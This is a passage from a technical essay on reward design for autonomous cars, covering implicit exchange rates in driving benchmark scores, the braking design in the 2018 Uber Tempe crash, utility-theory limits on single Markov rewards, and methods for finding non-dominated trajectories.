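The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same practice. It lists 13 publications that added their terms together and nine that tuned weights by hand, with no intuitive guidelines for choosing them. Several papers appear in both surveys, so the review is only partly new evidence. It also describes a plain sum as giving safety and progress the same weight, which isn't quite right, because a reward that deducts 1,000 points for a crash and 0.1 for each time step has its weights built into those numbers. The only method the review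 found for checking rewards was the set of checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which are impractical to do by hand in complex traffic.

### Exchange rates in benchmark scores

Researchers also use single scores to compare finished planners. NAVSIM is a benchmark that tests planners on recordings of real traffic. Its second version, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe, gives each planned four-second trajectory a score from 0 to 1. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026), a planning paper from November 2026, still uses this score. *FlowR2A* (2026) writes it out as

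score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16.

The four multiplied terms measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions (NC), stays on the drivable area (DAC), drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). The terms in brackets measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and comfort (HC and EC). Each term has a maximum of 1. As *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains, a zero on any multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while a high score on one term in brackets can offset a low score on another.

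Suppose a car is stopped behind a van. If it stays stopped, it gets 0 for progress and 1 for everything else, so it scores 11/16, or about 0.69. If it pulls out and hits another car, it scores 0. The benchmark therefore ranks standing still above crashing, unlike the seven rewards.

The score is much less strict about the chance of a crash. A perfect drive scores 1, so a planner that crashed in 31% of such scenes and drove perfectly in the rest would average the same as one that never moved. If each scene covered 40 metres, that would be one crash about every 110 metres. The benchmark is meant to compare planners rather than approve them for release, but this trade-off matters more if developers train a planner to maximize the score.

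The terms in brackets set further trade-offs. Failing the time-to-collision check lowers the score by 5/16, the same as making no progress, so a car that passes the van with a near miss scores no better than one that waits. Failing one comfort check lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the progress.

A car that goes round the van may also lose marks for driving in the wrong direction. Losing half of those marks caps its score at 0.5, so waiting would score better. But Cao and colleagues drop a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. Their example is a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. This is a sensible way to allow for necessary rule-breaking, though it means that which plan scores better can depend on what one driver did in the recording.

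The rates changed between versions, even where the weights did not. The first version, as *FlowR2A* gives it, was

score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12,

with a single comfort term, C. A standing car scored 7/12, or 0.58. Progress has kept its weight of 5, but because the new version has more terms in brackets, a standing car now scores 0.69. Someone who compared only the weights on progress would miss this.

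nuPlan, a related benchmark, multiplies its closed-loop score by an extra term for progress. A car that stays put when it should have moved can therefore score 0, the same as a car that hits a pedestrian.

Bench2Drive, which tests planners on simulated routes, takes the share of the route completed and multiplies it by a factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. One of the benchmark's two protocols also applies a factor of 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Two of those multiply to 0.49, so driving too slowly twice lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian, a trade-off that probably no one would endorse.

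Wang and colleagues compared eight planners with scores on both NAVSIM's first version and Bench2Drive. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress terms gave the same correlation. A weight sets an exchange rate between objectives, but it affects the choice only when the plans differ on the weighted objective. Comfort had a weight of 2 in the NAVSIM score, but all eight planners got at least 99.9% on it, so it had almost no effect on their order.

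The SafeDrive planner had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because the scores they compared came from the protocol that omits those penalties. Their advice to publish the separate scores alongside the total is still sound.

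### Braking and false alarms in the Tempe crash

A designer can also set an exchange rate by choosing a threshold or a delay, without writing down any weights. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

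Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held off braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits after that second, it braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

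The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | about 45 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and the software discards her earlier movements at each change |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software plans to steer round her |
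| 1.2 | 43.2 | Steering round her is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

We can use these speeds to make a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, with no lag in the brakes, and had kept within its limits, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The difference is small because, with jerk capped at 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full braking of 7 m/s². After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the same maximum braking and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. The jerk limit may therefore have mattered more than the delay, although Uber would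 have had to change both to get this benefit.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than to either of these. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The software also detected Herzberg more than four seconds before it recognized an emergency, and could have stopped the car with moderate braking in that time if it had predicted her path. But the NTSB did find that ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made the testing more dangerous.

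Some press coverage presented the design as a trade of safety for comfort. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that more cautious software is safer but brakes unnecessarily more often, which makes the ride less comfortable. Uber told investigators that the reason was false alarms, which affect safety as well as comfort, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The report does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so we can't conclude from the count that the delay was justified.

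To audit the delay, a designer would need to know how many false alarms there are for each real emergency. The delay reduces total harm only if

false alarms per real emergency × harm of one needless hard stop > harm added by braking a second later.

With a thousand false alarms for each real emergency, a designer who keeps the delay treats a thousand sudden stops as worse than losing a second when someone is in the road. The delay is less dangerous when the operator is attentive. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but also that Uber had done too little to keep its operators attentive.

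Uber later removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It told investigators that false alarms had not increased. If that also held at higher speeds, the old system would have been dominated, because the new one would be safer without more needless braking. But the evidence is limited, because the tests ran at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop and Uber had changed other parts of the software at the same time.

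### Correcting the weights and putting them in money

None of this rules out using a single reward. A person who picks A over C from a table also accepts an exchange rate. If they weigh discomfort as above, they treat one crash as at least as bad as 425,000 late arrivals. With a single reward, the designer can at least calculate, publish and correct the rate, although correct weights may not exist.

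NAVSIM shows that a scoring formula can be corrected. Its formula is public, so anyone can repeat the calculations above, and its developers have revised it. Driving direction had a weight of 0 in the first version and is now one of the multiplied terms. The official leaderboard also now uses a corrected version of the rule about human drivers, and *DriveFuture* (2026) labels scores from before and after that correction separately.

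A more practical defence of small collision penalties is that large ones can stop a car from learning. Suppose a car early in training crashes on half its trips. If a crashed trip scores −30,000 in total, as in the corrected worked case, the average trip scores about −15,000, while parking scores −5. The algorithm may learn to stay parked and never get the experience it needs to improve. If a crashed trip scores the original −10, the average trip scores 0 and the car keeps driving.

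Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In both cases, the designer fixes the true penalty beforehand, separately from any temporary one. They leave it to later work to show that cars can learn well this way.

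Knox and colleagues would also express the whole reward in money. It would then need no separate weights, and the total would be the expected net profit or loss to everyone affected. Reinforcement learning already uses monetary rewards for stock trading and tax collection, but they knew of no driving system trained on one.

Converting an exchange rate to money can make it look quite different. At $11.6 million for a statistical life and with one crash in a hundred fatal, as before, deaths cost an average of $116,000 per crash. Spread over 425,000 late arrivals, that is 27 cents each. If we ignore injuries and damage, a passenger who would pay a dollar to avoid being late would want the car to pass, even though 425,000 late arrivals sounded like a lot to weigh against one crash. If one crash in ten were fatal, the figure would be $2.73, and the car should wait. The choice therefore depends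 partly on how severe the crashes are, which people can investigate.

Other outcomes are harder to convert into money. Knox and colleagues give the example of breaking the law, which can lead to fines, lost time and even prison. These penalties do not cover the costs to police and courts. If a reward counted only the expected fine, the car would cross a double yellow line whenever the time saved was worth more to the passenger than the fine. People with higher incomes also tend to pay more to save time, so a car might take a greater risk with a pedestrian for a rich passenger than for a poor one.

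## Deciding whether one reward can express what is wanted

A designer can correct bad weights in a reward, but no positive weights rank plan B, edging out and passing slowly, above every other plan for the blocked lane. A designer who thinks B is the right plan therefore can't get it by tuning a weighted sum. Either preferring B is a mistake, or some reasonable preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

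### The case for a single number

Anyone who picks a plan for the blocked lane trades crashes against late arrivals, even without a formula, so the designer may as well write the trade-off down. However, the designer's choices may not all fit one exchange rate. Leaving discomfort aside, suppose a designer prefers B to both A (waiting) and C (passing promptly). Over 10 million manoeuvres, B causes 5 more crashes than A and 1.5 million fewer late arrivals, so choosing B over A treats a crash as no worse than 300,000 late arrivals. C causes 3 more crashes than B and 2.1 million fewer late arrivals, so rejecting C treats a crash as at least as bad as 700,000 late arrivals, and no single rate fits both choices. The designer might answer that each further crash matters more as the total rises, but a crash hurts its victims just as much whatever the total.

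A stronger argument for a single number comes from *utility theory*. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions, or *axioms*, for rational preferences between lotteries. A *lottery* here is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For a car, an outcome is a whole trip, and a plan is a lottery because the same plan can end in different ways. The axioms are:

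- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- *Independence*: a designer who prefers X to Y still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

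Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a designer's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, so that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

To find the numbers, the designer can give a crash a utility of 0 and a smooth, punctual trip a utility of 1, then decide the highest chance of a crash they would accept to turn a late trip into a punctual one. If that chance is 1 in 425,000, a late trip has a utility of 1 − 1/425,000, or about 0.999998. This is equivalent to an exchange rate of one crash to 425,000 late arrivals.

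The axioms are hard to dismiss. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend independence by imagining a coin that has been tossed but not yet shown. The designer gets Z if it landed heads, whatever they chose, and gets their choice of X or Y if it landed tails. If they prefer X to Y, they should choose X before seeing the coin. Continuity may look harder to accept, because it implies that greater punctuality can justify a small enough chance of a death. Many people would say it never can, but every drive carries some chance of a death, so someone who meant this literally would never use a car to save time.

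In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected total of a single number that an agent receives as it acts. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximizing such a reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities.

### From whole trips to a reward for each step

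Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a number for a whole trip, but a Markov decision process needs a reward for each step. This reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened earlier.

Suppose a passenger's annoyance grows with the square of the delay, so that the penalty is 100 points for being 10 minutes late and 400 for being 20 minutes late. These numbers work as utilities for whole trips. But the first minute of delay adds 1 point and the tenth adds 19, so the right penalty for waiting a minute depends on the delay so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a designer can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but computing this change may require a complete memory of the trip.

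They therefore looked for the condition that makes a Markov reward possible, and called it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let h and k be two ways the rest of a trip could go, and let t be a step that comes before either. In terms of the utility u, the condition is

u(t, then h) − u(t, then k) = γ(t) × [u(h) − u(k)],

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on the step t. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must shrink every such difference by the same factor. It can't reverse a preference or create one where there was none. If γ(t) is 1 and two trips are equally likely, the designer doesn't mind which of them gets an extra minute at a red light.

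Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy this condition and the four axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

and the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The five conditions are therefore both necessary and sufficient. The formula also covers the usual discount on later rewards, which is the case where γ(t) is the same number below 1 at every step.

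The preferences of a passenger with a train to catch can violate the fifth condition. Suppose the train leaves in 20 minutes, one route to the station takes 10 minutes and another takes exactly 20. If the passenger cares only about catching the train, the routes are equally good. But after a one-minute wait at the start, only the short route arrives in time. The difference in value between the routes has gone from zero to large, which can't result from multiplying it by a factor γ.

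As with peak acceleration, the designer can fix this by adding a variable to the state, in this case the current time, and penalizing any arrival after the train has left. For squared delay, the added variable is the delay so far. Many failures of the fifth condition can be fixed this way.

Without such additions, a Markov reward can express few non-linear utilities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers two Markov rewards on the same states and actions, with a constant discount factor of at least 0.5. If both rank every possible sequence of steps the same way, the total under one is the total under the other, rescaled and shifted. So a designer can't replace one reward with another whose total is, say, the logarithm of the original total. Economists often use logarithms and similar curves to represent caution about risk.

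A designer with a non-linear utility also has to decide whether to apply it to each trip or to the average trip. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the two possibilities as

E[u(total for a trip)] and u(E[total for a trip]),

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose one route is always 10 minutes late, while another is equally likely to be punctual or 20 minutes late. Squaring each trip's delay and then averaging gives 100 for the steady route and 200 for the variable one. Averaging first and then squaring gives 100 for both. A passenger making the trip once should square first, because they will experience one trip and not the average. An operator who answers for the average delay of a fleet might reasonably average first. However, only squaring first produces an expected utility, and a non-linear function of averages will generally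 break the independence axiom.

Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that carries passengers between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. By their theorem, a single reward can express the designer's preferences, however intricate the trade-offs, if those preferences satisfy the five conditions. If no such reward exists, the preferences break at least one condition, and the designer can find out which.

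Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from the designer's answers to questions about which of two short histories is better and what odds would make a mixture of histories exactly as good as the alternative. The work grows slightly faster than the number of combinations of observation and action. A taxi with cameras has far too many combinations for anyone to answer all the questions, so in practice the designer still has to guess at a formula and check it.

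The theorem also depends on how one defines a preference between policies, as Abel and Ho (2026) stress when they restate it in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if, from some point onwards, the designer always prefers what the first has produced so far. Abel and Ho consider this definition natural but not the only option. The choice makes little difference for taxi trips, because they end.

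### Combining separate objectives

The designer of an autonomous car usually starts with separate rewards for risk, lateness and comfort, and needs a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies as the rule does, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards also gives that ranking. So if the designer's rule isn't equivalent to a weighted sum, no single Markov reward on the same states can express it.

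The proof relies on how expected totals are calculated. Each policy determines how often, on average, the car takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less if there is a discount. The expected total for risk is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a fixed number. The expected totals for lateness, comfort and any single reward have the same form. So if the single reward's total depends only on the totals for the three objectives, it must combine them in fixed proportions.

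This excludes several rules that designers might want, including the weighted maximum, which scores a plan by its largest weighted cost. With weights of 4 on risk and 1 on the other objectives, it gives 40 for A, 25 for B, 36 for C, 48 for D and 45 for E, so B ranks first. The ranking is complete and has no cycles, yet no Markov reward ranks all the car's possible policies as this rule does. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards also cannot express hard limits or priority orders, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

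Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi supposed that each member of a group has a utility function and that the group has one too. He also assumed that whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For a car, the objectives take the place of the members. Skalse and Abate still needed a new proof, because Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every possible lottery, while a car can only produce the lotteries that its policies and the road allow.

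The linking condition is the easiest part to reject. The slow pass and the fast pass in the discussion of risk had the same expected harm, but the fast pass concentrated it in one severe crash. A designer who prefers the slow pass rejects the condition, which requires indifference when the expected totals match. That designer can still use a weighted sum by making severe crashes a separate objective.

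A coin toss between A and C beats B on every objective, with an expected risk of 5 against B's 6, lateness of 22 against 25 and discomfort of 3 against 3.5. Under the independence axiom, the coin toss can't be better than B unless A or C is. So anyone who accepts the axioms and cares only about these expected values must rank A or C above B. To defend B, the designer has to reject an axiom or name something else that matters, such as never exposing anyone to a manoeuvre as risky as C.

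A designer who only needs one particular policy to come out best can easily avoid these problems. Skalse and Abate show that a reward of 0 for every action the policy would take and −1 for every other action makes the policy optimal, provided that it doesn't randomize and depends only on the present situation. Such a reward can put even B first.

But the designer then has to know the right action in every situation beforehand, so the reward doesn't help find it. The reward also doesn't distinguish sensibly between C and the swerve D, since both are just departures from B. Skalse and Abate argue that this matters because algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment. The car's behavior will depend on how the reward ranks the policies that the algorithm can find.

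A single reward can also fall short when more than one policy is acceptable. Suppose a street has two parked vans, and the passenger is happy for the car to pass both or wait behind both, but dislikes it doing one and then the other. With a Markov reward, pass-then-pass and wait-then-wait have the same combined total as pass-then-wait and wait-then-pass, because each pair contains the same four actions. The two consistent policies therefore can't both score above the two inconsistent ones. Abel and Ho describe an earlier proof that, for this sort of reason, no Markov reward can express certain sets of acceptable policies. The remedy is again to enlarge the state, here with a record of what the car did at the first van.

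### A limit that breaks independence

Suppose the designer's rule is to minimize lateness while keeping expected risk at or below 6 crashes per 10 million manoeuvres. B meets the limit exactly and C doesn't, so the rule ranks B above C. Now mix each of them half and half with A:

| | Expected risk | Lateness | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 25 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 4 | No |
| Half A, half B | 3.5 | 32.5 | Yes |
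| Half A, half C | 5 | 22 | Yes |

Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer prefers the one with C, which has less lateness. But the designer prefers B to C when comparing them directly, and this reversal breaks the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with abstract rewards.

The reversal could happen on a real street. Suppose oncoming traffic forces the car to wait (plan A) behind half of all vans, and the road is clear at the other half. A designer who applies the rule to all vans together will tell the car to use C whenever the road is clear. But if the car applies the same rule again when it reaches a van with a clear road, it will choose B.

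A fixed weight on risk never causes this. With a weight of 1 on lateness and 0 on discomfort, B and C tie when the weight on risk is 7, and so do their mixtures with A.

The example could count against either the limit or the axiom, but the argument about the hidden coin counts against the limit. Once the car can see that the road is clear, it makes no difference to anyone on this street that the car might have had to wait. The argument relies on what Bowling and colleagues call *sequential consistency*, the principle that a continuation that is best if some event occurs should still be best once the event has occurred. They think this principle is much harder to reject than independence in general, and point out that limits on expected totals violate it.

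Many people also break independence when no limit is involved. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. The two cases differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which gives $1 million in the first case and nothing in the second. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite this as a reason to doubt that rewards can capture every attitude to risk. Bowling and colleagues answer a more general version of this objection by separating how people behave from the goals they would state on reflection. A designer writing down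 goals for a car has time to reflect, so the way people gamble is weak evidence against independence here.

The purpose of the limit seems to matter more. A regulator may want to cap the number of crashes a fleet causes in a year. Because such a cap applies to the total, it makes sense to accept risk where doing so saves the most time. The designer should then choose one policy for all vans, with C for clear roads, and make sure the car doesn't reapply the limit at each van. Choosing a policy once and keeping to it is not irrational, even though no Markov reward represents the ranking behind it.

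If the limit exists to protect each person the car meets, it should apply to every manoeuvre separately rather than to an average. A cyclist coming the other way faces a risk of 9 when the car uses C, and is no safer because the car waited at other vans. Applying the limit to each manoeuvre rules out C even as part of a mixture, and removes the reversal. But it also accepts B and rejects an even mixture of A and C, although the mixture has the lower overall chance of a crash (5 against 6). That will seem odd to someone who cares only about the number of crashes, but not to someone who thinks every road user is owed the same protection.

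The limit on expected risk also violates continuity. Under the rule, B is better than A because it is less late, and A is better than C because C is over the limit. Continuity requires some mixture of B and C to be exactly as good as A. But B is already at the limit, so any chance of C puts the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than A. Even a one-in-a-million chance raises the expected risk to 6.000003, a difference too small for any test to detect.

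Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that priority orders violate only continuity, so they still satisfy independence. A designer who objects to trading safety against other objectives but accepts the hidden-coin argument therefore has a reason to prefer a priority order to a limit on expected risk. However, no single utility function can represent a priority order either.

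### When the designer cannot compare two plans

Completeness requires the designer to prefer one option or be indifferent between them, so "I don't know" isn't an allowed answer. Being indifferent is different from being undecided. If A and C were equally good, any small improvement to A would make A better. But a designer who can't decide between them will probably still be undecided if A's lateness falls from 40% to 39%.

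Abel and colleagues note that writing down a reward rules out such gaps, and they ask whether this is always appropriate. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has discussed whether values such as justice and happiness can be compared. The economist Robert Aumann criticized completeness in 1962 for demanding too much of people, and developed a utility theory without it.

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) shows that if preferences satisfy the expected utility axioms other than completeness, with a somewhat stronger form of continuity, a set of utility functions represents them instead of a single one. One lottery is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. When the functions disagree, the preferences do not rank the two lotteries.

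For the blocked lane, the designer might be sure only that a crash is as bad as somewhere between 300,000 and 1 million late arrivals. With weights of 1 on lateness and discomfort, that means a weight on risk from 3 to 10. The totals at the two ends are:

| Plan | Risk weight 3 | Risk weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 52 |
| B | 46.5 | 88.5 |
| C | 35 | 98 |
| D | 49 | 133 |
| E | 55 | 76 |

A beats B and E at both ends of the weight range, and therefore at every weight in between, because each plan's total changes linearly with the weight. C beats D in the same way. A vague judgement about the value of a crash has thus reduced five plans to two, A and C, which the designer can't rank. Dominance is the extreme case of this method, since one plan dominates another exactly when it has a better total under every set of positive weights.

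The car still has to choose between plans that the designer has not ranked, but it should not treat them as interchangeable. If it did, it could start to pull out, switch back to waiting and end up behind the van again, having taken a risk and gained nothing. That is worse than waiting all along, even though the car never switched to a plan that the designer ranked lower. To prevent this, the designer can make the car keep to its first choice unless a better plan becomes available.

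### The dispute over "Reward Is Enough"

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* in reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. They accept that agents may learn by maximizing reward, but object to the assumption that the reward should be one number.

Silver and his co-authors wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and said such solutions usually would not generalize. Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They added that weighted sums can't find some non-dominated policies, such as B, and that no single number can represent a priority order.

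They are right about both limits, but this doesn't settle whether a designer should want B or a priority order. Someone who accepts the five conditions can hold that losing those options doesn't matter. Vamplew and colleagues also point out that the way the brain trades off food against water changes with hunger and thirst. This argument is weaker, because a single reward can also depend on the state. For example, a car's reward can penalize lateness more heavily when the state includes the passenger having a train to catch.

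Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument when nobody foresaw a change, because the state can't include it. Suppose an operator sets all three weights to 1 and later learns that passengers mind rough driving much more than it had assumed, so the weight on discomfort should be 20. If the car has stored the cost vectors, it can compute the new totals at once and switch from C, which now scores 93, to E, which scores 68. If it has stored only the old totals, it has to measure or learn everything again, because it can't work out how much of each total came from discomfort.

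This advantage remains even if the operator's preferences satisfy all five axioms before and after the change. The car can use a single reward at any one time, as long as it keeps the separate costs that make up that reward. This takes more storage and computation, and the car can switch only to plans it has kept or can still find.

Vamplew and colleagues apply their argument to self-driving cars, which have to limit travel time, energy use and the expected harm to occupants, other people, animals and property. The engineers are probably not experts in ethics or law, and they may not be accountable for what the car does. Other people therefore have to set the trade-offs, and they need to see the options. Separate objectives also make it easier to find out after an accident whether the car estimated the risk wrongly or gave it too little weight.

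A defender of *Reward Is Enough* could reply that an agent with a single reward might develop separate objectives by itself. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible, but an artificial agent would have to change its own internal structure to do the same, and they think it is more practical for designers to build the objectives in. This seems right for cars, because *Reward Is Enough* is about how intelligence could arise, while a car's designer already measures risk, lateness and comfort separately and would gain little by discarding those figures.

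### A checklist for using one reward

A single Markov reward can express what the designer wants if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Can the designer rank any two plans, or say that they are equally good? If not, a range of weights may still narrow the choice.
2. Are the rankings free of cycles? If they aren't, the designer has to revise them, because no utility function can follow a cycle.
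3. Does the choice between two plans stay the same when both come with the same chance of a third? A limit on average risk fails this test.
4. For every bad outcome, is there some chance of it, however small, that the designer would accept for an ordinary benefit? A strict priority for safety fails this test.
5. Does the state record everything about the past that affects how good the next steps are? If not, the designer can add what is missing, such as the time or the delay so far.

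A designer who builds the reward by adding up separate objectives should ask two more questions:

6. Do the expected totals for the objectives cover everything that matters, and do the exchange rates between them stay constant? If something is missing, it may need an objective of its own. If the exchange rates vary with the totals, a weighted sum is the wrong rule.
7. Will the weights stay right for as long as the car uses them? If they may change, the car should store the cost vectors and apply the weights only when it chooses a plan.

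## Computing non-dominated routes and trajectories

The table for the blocked lane listed five plans with their costs. A real planner first has to find its plans among far more routes and trajectories than it could list. The methods below do this for fixed plans, assuming the car can predict each plan's costs.

### Sweeping the weights of a sum

The simplest method reuses a single-objective planner. The designer picks a set of weights, finds the plan with the lowest weighted sum of the objectives, changes the weights and repeats. Any plan that minimizes this sum with positive weights is non-dominated. On a road map, each run is a fast shortest-path search.

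For the blocked lane, this sweep finds A (waiting), C (passing promptly) and E (waiting longer), but never B (edging out and passing slowly). As we saw with the coin toss between A and C, the average of their cost vectors, (5, 22, 3), is lower than B's on every objective. B's total is therefore higher than the average of A's and C's totals whatever the weights, so at least one of those two plans always has a lower total than B. Yet nothing dominates B, because the average is not a plan that the car can drive. B is an *unsupported plan*, which is a non-dominated plan that no weighted sum ranks first.

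B is unsupported because it is only a moderately good compromise, and minimizing a weighted sum selects a compromise only when it is better than the straight line between the alternatives. If B's lateness were 17 instead of 25, weights of 4.5 on risk, 1 on lateness and 0 on discomfort would give B a total of 44, compared with 44.5 for both A and C.

Evenly spaced weights also waste runs. In a test by Razzaq and colleagues, one objective had a much larger range than the other, and every weight setting past about the halfway point produced the same trajectory.

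Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, choose the weights one set at a time instead. They measure error by *regret*. If the designer turns out to want weights that the planner never tried, the regret is how much higher the weighted total is with the best stored plan than with the best possible one. The lowest achievable total is a concave function of the weights, so the algorithm can calculate an upper limit on the regret between the weights already tried. It then runs the planner where this limit is highest.

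For example, suppose the only objectives are risk and lateness, with weights that add up to 1. The planner returns A when all the weight is on risk and C when it is all on lateness. The limit on regret is then highest, at about 6.5, where the weight on risk is 9/11. Running the planner there finds nothing better than A and C, which tie at 8.1, while B scores 9.5. The limit falls to zero, so three runs are enough to prove that no other weights would produce a better plan.

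Botros and colleagues tested the method on a simple model of a car with a limited turning circle, using trajectory length, total squared jerk and peak jerk as objectives. They compared it with evenly spaced weights, and both methods started with the best trajectory for each single objective. Adding three trajectories with the new method reduced the median error to 8%, while adding ten with evenly spaced weights left it at 16%. But the guarantee applies only to weighted sums. In the example above, the regret is zero although B is missing.

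### Why obstacles create gaps

A weighted sum can find the whole front when averaging any two trajectories gives a third that the car can drive and that does at least as well on every objective as the average of the two. For example, on an empty road, the average of gentle and hard braking is medium braking. If discomfort grows with the square of the deceleration, medium braking causes less discomfort than the average of the other two.

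An obstacle that the car can pass on either side breaks this pattern. Averaging a path to the left of a parked van with a path to the right gives a path through the van. Timing has the same effect, since a plan halfway between pulling out before an oncoming car and pulling out after it may cause a collision. The usable trajectories therefore fall into separate groups, and the front can have a dent where the best plans switch from one group to another, with the plans in the dent being unsupported.

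A weighted sum can miss some plans when one of the costs is non-convex, as distance from an obstacle usually is, but it doesn't always. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) go slightly too far in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* when they state that it must. If one trajectory is best on every objective, any weighted sum with positive weights will find it, however irregular the costs are.

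### The weighted maximum

The weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarization, can rank B first:

score of p = max(w₁ × risk, w₂ × lateness, w₃ × discomfort).

With weights of 1/6, 1/25 and 1/3.5, the plans score as follows:

| Plan | Weighted risk | Weighted lateness | Weighted discomfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 1.60 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.16 | 1.14 | 1.50 |
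| D | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| E | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.29 | 1.80 |

B has the lowest score. The weights are the reciprocals of B's costs, and weights chosen this way work for any non-dominated plan with positive costs. The chosen plan scores exactly 1. Another plan could score 1 or less only if it were at least as good on every objective, which non-dominance rules out unless its costs are identical. So minimizing the weighted maximum can find every point on the front.

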